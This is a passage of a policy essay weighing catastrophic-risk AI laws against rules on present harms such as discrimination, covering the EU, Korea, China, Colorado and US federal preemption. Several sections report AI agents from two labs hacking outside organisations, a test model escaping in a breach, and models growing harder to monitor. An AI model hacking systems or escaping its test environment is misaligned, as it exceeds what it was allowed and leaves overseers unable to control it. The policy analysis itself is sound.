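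Europe has already acted on some present harms. Its bans on social scoring and similar practices have applied since February 2025, and the main transparency duties began in August 2026. The Omnibus also added bans. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December no one may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the percentage that a developer can be fined for neglecting a catastrophic risk.

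Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. The rules on high-risk uses need standards for many kinds of products and working regulators across 27 countries, while Chapter V needed one office in Brussels and a code for a small number of companies. That difference would also have existed under two separate statutes, so the delay is weak evidence for or against combining them.

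The postponement does show that lawmakers can easily delay one half of a combined law without the other. Lawfare points out that postponing the high-risk duties did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. This should partly reassure anyone who feared that slow rules on hiring tools would hold up the rules on catastrophic risk. But lawmakers could just as easily have delayed the general-purpose model rules in Chapter V and left the rest alone.

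The halves do compete for staff. Besides supervising models with systemic risk, the AI Office handles copyright duties, some complaints about intimate images, and the supervision of AI products whose makers built the underlying model themselves. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described a group of 38 officials that the EU introduced just before its powers took effect. Pour Demain, a think tank, considered the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A busy office could neglect catastrophic risk without any change in the law.

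### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them, sending two sets of formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These summaries are meant partly to let copyright holders check whether their work was included.

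By October the AI Office was concentrating on the summer's break-ins. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the requests covered matters such as whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

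The Commission sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that both had reported incidents, but that her officials still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot help much with incidents a developer has not noticed. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Uuk writes that the Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

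Virkkunen described the requests as a first step that investigations could follow, though the press has called this an investigation. The Commission has not announced a fine or a corrective order. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, two other groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluating the models to removing them from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the compute and test results that developers declare, since the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

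The Commission may have to win a legal argument before it can punish anyone for the break-ins. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing, as one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market.

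The wording gives each side some support. The exclusion seems to fit an unreleased model exactly. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, which would mean little if the law covered nothing before release. The two could be reconciled by reading the law to require developers to consider the risks of development only for models they later put on the market.

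The official's reading would let the Commission act after a model escapes, but it is poorly suited to preventing an escape. If two developers ran the same careless test, the law would apply only to the one whose model escaped. Neither would have had a clear duty beforehand to show that its test environment was secure. The EU's law may share this weakness with the AI Kill Switch Act, which also leaves out testing.

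### South Korea's single article on powerful systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It promotes the country's AI industry and regulates "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. Only Article 32 is specifically about the safety of very powerful systems.

Article 32 applies above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. When the law took effect, the threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in California. A developer whose system exceeds it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and give the results to the science ministry. The article does not mention weapons, mass casualties or loss of control. The developer of the hacking model would have to manage the model's risks but would decide, at least at first, whether those risks included a blackout.

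The penalties are light. The ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. That would add about 0.03% to the cost of a training run of that size, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost.

The same ministry administers both parts of the Korean law, and developers have no separate code to follow, so the two parts are more closely integrated than in Europe. But Article 32 has its own compute threshold and applies however customers use the system. It is a very small frontier regime inside a general law, without the definition of catastrophe that most frontier regimes depend on.

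### China's framework, which binds nobody

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to treating catastrophic risk as one risk among many. A national standards committee, TC260, and the country's computer emergency response team released it in September 2024 and updated it in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe it as non-binding guidance. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications and those that affect society more widely. It covers loss of human control and the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and the update made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

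The proposed framework would grade risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. It has no compute threshold that separates frontier developers from everyone else. A hacking model could receive a high risk grade for its abilities, and a weaker model could receive one because it controlled a power station.

China's binding AI rules mostly concern harms other than catastrophic ones. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values and does not discriminate. A 2025 national standard covers 31 kinds of risk in content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current measures mainly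 address harmful content and security problems, so the hacking model might pass without anyone testing it on a mock electricity network.

Some organisations in China are already looking for such dangers. A government-affiliated research institute examined 15 code-writing models and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often amateurs could get a model to produce complete attack code. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework for frontier developers in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which call for more safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead a developer to restrict further development or release.

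The government also takes the possibility of an AI disaster seriously. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But an emergency plan mainly covers what officials do after an incident begins, and it contains no rule for when a developer should stop training a model.

A newer Chinese-led document takes a similar approach to the voluntary framework. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which states that it does not represent any country's position, divides frontier AI risks into five areas, including catastrophic and existential risk. It ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks. But where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds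 in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down.

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make similar precautions compulsory by requiring catastrophic-risk evaluations and ordering frontier developers to maintain safety policies. They show how these measures could fit into the prevention and monitoring stages of the country's existing emergency system. If China took their advice, it would keep its general framework and add dedicated frontier rules to it.

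## Does a focus on catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Zhang and colleagues recommend that China add frontier rules to a general framework. A government that does this needs time and money for both, and critics of the focus on catastrophe doubt that present harms will get a fair share of them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later DAIR (2023), an AI research institute, published a reply by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their listed co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They complained that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power in a few hands.

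They also argued that people who think of an AI system as a mind with its own aims may forget to hold its builders responsible. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. Like frontier laws, these would regulate developers, so the dispute is more about which harms justify regulation than about whom to regulate.

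Just before Britain's international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, protested in an open letter to the prime minister, quoted at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories objected to a closed event about the remote risks of frontier systems, at which the companies building those systems would help to shape the rules. They pointed to people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan.

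In the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson observed that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. In their view, only this approach can limit AI's current and potential dangers, so a purely technical programme would fail even at preventing catastrophe.

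These critics make claims about public attention, about institutions and money, and about the law. Each claim is testable, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Scary headlines and ordinary worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) test the claim about attention most directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

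Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have. The table shows how the existential headlines changed participants' ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
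| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

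Only one of the seven changes supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the first study, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms too. Participants in the third study considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

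Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their title. Participants read for only a few minutes, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and biased hiring eight out of ten, but a congressional committee with time for only one hearing has to pick one. The experiments provide little evidence about that choice.

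Other research suggests that the risk of extinction does not attract much public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They add that years of warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want such pressure, so they have an interest in which messages work, but their result is consistent with the ratings in the Zurich experiments.

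Attention to AI as a whole can also grow. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. When voters are this interested in AI, legislators have less need to choose between AI problems.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues dissent, arguing that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites their argument. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

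*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument about policy into steps, asking whether talk of existential risk causes politicians to focus on the future and whether that focus could distract them from current harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside the talk of extinction. This is useful evidence, but attention to discrimination could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without that talk. The paper also dates from January 2025, before several of the policy changes that critics now complain about.

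### Who got the money, and who got a seat

Lazar and Nelson mentioned the £100 million that the British government had put into a new taskforce on advanced models. To show that this crowded out work on present harms, one would need to know how ministers would otherwise have spent the money. They might have spent it on checking welfare algorithms for bias, or on something unrelated to AI. The same problem applies to the companies' cuts to trust and safety teams, which might have happened even if nobody had worried about extinction.

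The complaint about who gets a seat at summits is stronger. A summit lasts two days and has a limited guest list, so time spent on loss of control leaves less time for workplace surveillance. Kate Bell of Britain's Trades Union Congress told Cantwell-Corn that unions and wider civil society had been denied proper representation at Bletchley. Governments broadened the agenda at later summits, which suggests that the narrow focus was a choice and could be reversed.

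Definitions also influence budgets because they determine which researchers and officials count as working on safety. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an essay based on a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers, warns that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems. That focus might also persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

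The first American AI safety institute had a broader remit, which ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. The institute has since lost most of that breadth, and its British counterpart dropped bias from its remit when the government renamed it in 2025.

In the United States, the new administration seems to have dropped the other subjects because it disliked them, not because catastrophic risk pushed them out, although the timing might suggest otherwise. The White House told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, and it did not move the resources it took from other work to catastrophic risk. The American institute's $10 million a year is too little to suggest that catastrophic risk dominates the budget. The critics have a better case in Britain, where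 the government replaced a wider idea of safety with security.

### A shorter list in Brussels

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest example of present harms getting less priority than catastrophic ones. An early draft included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks for developers to assess. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved it to a secondary list of risks for developers to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made protecting fundamental rights close to optional.

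Discrimination is not among the four risks that the final Code singles out. A developer must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it has far more discretion over whether to count discrimination as one.

The Code's drafters had a respectable legal reason for treating discrimination differently from catastrophic risks. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a crude program from ten years ago could discriminate. Helping an amateur make a nerve agent fits that definition much better. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights and a model's reach. When many employers' hiring tools share one biased model, its developer is in the best position to find the bias, and the final Code does not clearly require it to look.

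Job applicants in Europe have to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data protection laws until the postponed rules on high-risk uses apply to AI hiring tools.

This happened inside a general law. The drafters had only one chapter on systemic risk, so they had to choose which harms to include. They would not have faced that choice with a separate statute on catastrophic risk, but they might have had no chapter in which to cover discrimination at all.

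### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that requires much less. California, New York and Illinois were pressing ahead with frontier laws at the time, so Colorado is the obvious place to look for evidence that a focus on catastrophe crowds out present harms.

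Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job and the employer's software ranks her too low for an interview. Colorado's old AI law would have required both the software's developer and the employer to take care to avoid discrimination, and the employer to have a risk management programme and an impact assessment. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, lists all of these among the requirements that legislators removed.

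Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the applicant's rights from 1 January 2027. The employer must tell her that it uses such software and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain the software's role. She can correct false information about herself and, to the extent "commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it. But she cannot sue under the new law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

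The notice may help her if the software confused her with somebody else. It is less likely to reveal discrimination, which is hard to detect from a single rejection. Somebody would have to compare thousands of applications to discover that the software ranked women lower than equally qualified men, and the old law used impact assessments to make employers check for this. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, but she may not know that she has a case.

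The timing is evidence that concern about catastrophe did not cause the changes to Colorado's AI Act. Governor Polis complained about the law's complex compliance regime when he signed it in 2024, more than a year before California enacted the first frontier law. Business groups then lobbied for changes, and legislators tried and failed to agree on them in 2025. Duball (2026) reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that the governor wanted to reduce the law's cost and its effect on the economy.

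Pressure increased in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court and the Justice Department moved to join the case. They argued that the law's discrimination provisions were unconstitutional. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. Legislators introduced the replacement at the start of May, and it passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 within about a week (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

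Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the 2024 law's failure on the industry's spending and the federal government's change of direction. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reported that he told colleagues the technology companies had spent enough to build the state capitol a new wing. Rodriguez has a reason to blame lobbyists for his law's failure, but the lawsuit and the governor's complaints are on record. A consumer health advocate who had helped negotiate the compromise also supported it.

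The main opponents of Colorado's old law were evidently not trying to make room for rules on catastrophic risk. The administration that attacked the law also opposed frontier rules. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. Polis had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have stopped frontier laws too.

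Frontier laws may be easier to pass. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a few very large companies, while Colorado's old law affected many employers, lenders and insurers, whom the state's chamber of commerce could represent. That would explain why frontier laws made progress while laws like Colorado's lost support, without one trend causing the other. It is still bad for the applicant in Denver, because legislators who want to act on AI can choose the option that draws less opposition.

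### What would a federal frontier law displace?

A federal law on catastrophic risk could directly crowd out work on present harms, as critics fear, if it also preempted state laws on those harms. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, came close to doing this. Its sponsors, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, each accepted some of what the other wanted. Obernolte had long wanted to displace state AI laws, and Trahan wanted more oversight of developers.

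| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not have | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New substantive duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting | Weaker rules than the federal ones |
| What would survive | Rules on how people use AI; general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws | General laws; rules for organisations and people using AI; protections for minors; rules on what states buy | Also state laws more protective than the bill |
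| Duration | Three years, unless Congress renewed it | No expiry date in the summary from Trahan's office | Full text not yet published |

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) quotes the June wording. By Saxena's account, it would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. The authors of "Stochastic Parrots" had asked for disclosure of training data in 2023, and had praised the idea of watermarks even in the letter they attacked. For those two laws, the critics' fear would have come true.

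The line between developing a model and using it is also hard to draw. Colorado's new law requires the developer of a hiring tool to describe the categories of data it trained on, so that employers know the tool's limits. A company could argue that this regulates development, and the state could reply that it regulates hiring. In a June letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states predicted that the industry would use the provision in court to strike down state measures. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who signed the letter, criticised the three-year freeze at a panel in December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith attributes the freeze to the "Frontier AI Act", but it came from the June draft.

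Opinion on the June draft was mostly hostile, though some critics wanted to fix it. The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass it as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The FRONTIER Act is much narrower and targets state frontier laws such as SB 53. Judging by the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, state laws on deepfakes, fraud and employers' use of hiring software should remain in force.

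In that summary, the words "frontier AI catastrophic-risk" come before "transparency", but it isn't certain that they also limit "third-party auditing" and "incident reporting". Suppose a state required every developer of hiring software to pay an outsider to test it for racial bias. A company could argue that this was a new duty on an AI developer concerning outside audits, and that the exception for rules on use protects only duties on the employer. The state would have the better argument, given the clause's stated aim, but Congress could remove the doubt by repeating "frontier AI catastrophic-risk" before each of the other two terms.

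EPIC has fought most forms of preemption, but its published objections concern action by the president and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more than the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a proposed FTC statement of July 2026, under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warns that even the narrower law that replaced Colorado's original might be at risk. This threat to a law on present harms does not come from any law about catastrophe.

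At the December panel, Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, said that Congress should find the strongest protections the states have passed and match them. Courts could then deal with direct contradictions between state and federal law case by case.

Trahan's proposal of 19 November would partly do this. Under "floor" preemption, the federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws exceed it. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72 but not require an outside audit, making its law stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would solve most of this problem.

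Technology companies want a single national standard because different rules in each state are expensive, particularly for small firms. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and that nearly all of the savings are extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The argument about small firms has little force against frontier laws, since small firms do not train models with 10^26 operations. It has more force against laws like Colorado's, so a deal that gives companies relief from state rules will tend to make protections against present harms negotiable.

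### Catastrophes without an incident

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption in the debate so far that catastrophic and present harms are separate. She distinguishes two kinds of threat to the survival of humanity or of organised society. A "decisive" risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a very capable system escaping control and seizing power. An "accumulative" risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

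Suppose that for ten years criminals use cloned voices to impersonate banks and hospitals, until people stop trusting phone calls. Fake videos lead them to doubt official warnings. Automated cyberattacks force electricity companies to spend on repairs instead of backup equipment. Then a hurricane cuts off the power, families ignore evacuation orders, and thousands die. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be far worse but would come about in the same way.

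None of this would qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Each fraud is too small to meet their single-incident test. The hurricane is large enough, but it did not involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a crime without human oversight or escaping control. A developer could therefore comply fully with both laws without considering its part in such a decline.

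The "single incident" test does have a practical purpose. A developer can test whether its model will break into a network, and can report a break-in within 72 hours. It cannot report a decline in public trust, and nobody could say how much of the decline each company's model had caused. The EU's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to society as a whole, can cover slow damage but makes it less clear to developers what to look for.

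General laws against fraud, intrusion and unsafe products suit accumulative risk better, because they reduce small harms before they build up. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival might therefore have a reason to support Colorado's old law or a well-funded FTC. The strength of that reason depends on whether small harms compound, and societies have absorbed a great deal of fraud and propaganda without collapsing. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes plausible ways existing AI could add to threats such as nuclear war or pandemics. It deliberately leaves out most of the benefits and does not estimate the net effect.

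### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophe could work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and describes people supporting the same policy for different reasons. For example, one person might want developers to disclose how they trained a model because this could reveal dangerous abilities, and another because it could reveal that the training data included stolen novels. Both could support the same bill without agreeing on which concern matters more.

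The "Stochastic Parrots" response to the pause letter endorsed watermarking but rejected almost everything else in the letter. Whether both sides gain from a law depends on its details. SB 53 requires incident reports, and people worried about fraud might welcome them if they covered more than catastrophic dangers. A wider definition of an incident would cover their concerns, but it would also give officials many more reports to read. Better drafting can't reconcile people who disagree about the measure itself, such as a ban on publishing a model's weights.

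Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), warn that if the two communities cannot discuss risk productively, society may end up managing neither kind. A related argument is that the two kinds of harm have common causes, such as companies rushing to release products without outside oversight. xAI, for example, sued over Colorado's rules on discrimination and also released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. The organisations that protested about Bletchley argued similarly that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. But some causes differ. A loan model may discriminate because its data reflect past discrimination, and fixing that will not stop another model from explaining how to grow a pathogen.

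Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) think the supposed conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" reflects real differences in approach, but they are more concerned that it makes people who should be cooperating trust each other less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different problems that need different names. Albergotti agrees, and compares having one agency for everything to asking US workplace safety inspectors to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. Nelson replied that safety work had always included a broad range of harms, and that those who wanted to narrow the term were the ones changing it.

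*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) agrees with Nelson on one point, arguing that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks. That is sound advice for researchers, since a method for finding hidden behaviour in a model may expose both sabotage and bias. It matters less for statutes, because a legislature can write separate laws on weapons and hiring even if the same engineers help with both.

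California is the best evidence that separate laws on catastrophic risk and present harms don't crowd each other out. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Governor Newsom has signed measures on chatbots and deepfake pornography as well as SB 53. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, even though the industry had asked him in May to veto it. Around the same time, Colorado was abandoning most of its own broad law. However, keeping the laws separate only makes it possible to have both, and a state still has to pass each one. Colorado dropped its duty of care and has no frontier law either.

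## Does a general framework dilute catastrophic risk?

Safety advocates fear that an organisation with one framework for every AI risk will neglect the rarest and worst ones. Some critics have the opposite worry and think catastrophe takes up too much attention.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. The title uses the writer Nassim Taleb's term for a rare event with an extreme impact that people find easy to explain only afterwards. Kolt agrees that policymakers have to deal with biased lending and loss of privacy, but he says far fewer resources have gone to larger dangers, such as AI failures in critical infrastructure. He was writing about the European Union's AI Act when it was still a proposal, and the final law has a chapter on the most capable models.

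### Four ways to lose sight of a disaster

A long list of risks, such as the 12 in NIST's Generative AI Profile, makes it hard to decide what to do first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, calls prioritising AI's many risks a key challenge for policymakers. Guidance often tells organisations to start with the most likely or most harmful risks, but the report adds that it is not always clear which risks those are.

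Listing risks together also encourages people to add them up. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. A developer might then use a halving of its privacy complaints to help justify releasing a model that can attack a power grid. They write that it is still unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

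Frequent harms also leave better records. A bank can count the loans its software wrongly refused, but researchers have no series of AI-caused blackouts to study. Ziosi and colleagues explain that analysts may have to rely on expert judgement for rare and severe risks, and that little is known about how well this works for frontier AI. However, they also say that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to measure. Methods that depend on data favour harms that are easy to count, and these may not include catastrophe or discrimination.

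A third problem is that organisations set their own risk tolerance for losses that other people would suffer. Kolt argues that AI developers have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not pay for harm spread across society. Some standard methods make this problem worse. Risk-bearing capacity, for example, measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. Murray points out in AI Frontiers that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a particular person or company.

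*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. This comparison counts against most frontier safety policies as much as against NIST's framework, because developers choose the limits in both.

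The last concern is that a framework that applies to everyone can require only what everyone can do. A clinic with appointment software cannot hire experts in nerve agents, so a common rule might only require organisations to record their tests. Barrett and colleagues favour putting catastrophic risk in the general framework, but their work illustrates this pressure. In a 2021 paper, NIST ended a paragraph on catastrophic risks by promising "broadly adoptable" guidance. That aim helps explain why Barrett and colleagues kept their own additions small. They also acknowledged that guidance detailed enough for one industry may be unusable in others.

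A framework with broad coverage can still set high standards. According to Behrens and Özcan, food businesses in most countries must register with the authorities, but those that process animal products need a licence. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations could use a few screening questions to identify the AI systems that need an in-depth assessment. The clinic would only have to answer the questions, while the developer of the hacking model would also have to carry out the in-depth assessment.

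### A million wrong decisions against one disaster

Suppose an official has to rank two AI risks by expected annual cost. In the first, automated systems make a million wrongful decisions a year, such as stopping a benefit or refusing a loan, and each costs its victim $1,000, for a total of $1 billion. The second is a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. Its expected cost is $100 million a year, so it ranks well below the wrongful decisions.

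The official can check the first figure against complaints and court records, but the probability of the disaster is much closer to a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many aspects of how general-purpose AI will develop remain "deeply uncertain". If the probability could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the expected cost could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion.

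| Annual chance of the disaster | Expected annual cost | Rank against the wrongful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | Lower |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | Lower |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Lower |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Higher |

The official might choose the middle row as a compromise, but averaging the rows gives a different result. If all five probabilities are equally plausible, the average expected cost is about $2.2 billion, and the disaster ranks first. Nine-tenths of that average comes from the bottom row, where the probability is 1 in 100. Someone who thought that probability was absurd and removed the row would get an average of about $280 million, and the disaster would rank second again. The ranking therefore depends on which probabilities the official considers plausible, and incident data can't settle that.

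Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single number in a risk register can compress uncertainty and look more precise than it is, especially when people use such numbers to compare different kinds of risk or divide up a budget. One remedy is to record a range, which the EU's Code of Practice allows developers to do, but the Code also accepts a one-word score such as "moderate".

Expected cost also leaves out whether anyone could compensate the victims, which is much easier after a wrongful refusal than after a disaster that wrecks the economy. A low rank doesn't mean the official should ignore the disaster. If $1 million of testing would halve a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would prevent $50 million of expected losses a year, so it would be worth funding whatever the disaster's rank.

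### Limits that do not depend on the ranking

A general framework could address this problem by setting a separate tolerance for each level of severity, as American nuclear regulation already does. Behrens and Özcan report that a reactor's operator must show that the chance of damage to the core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the chance of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million. An operator that exceeds the stricter limit cannot compensate by reducing minor workplace injuries.

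If the official applied the 1 in a million limit to the trillion-dollar disaster, the uncertainty would matter much less. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times the limit, and even the most optimistic figure in the table only just meets it. The official still would not know which risk had the higher expected cost, but would know that the disaster needed more safeguards.

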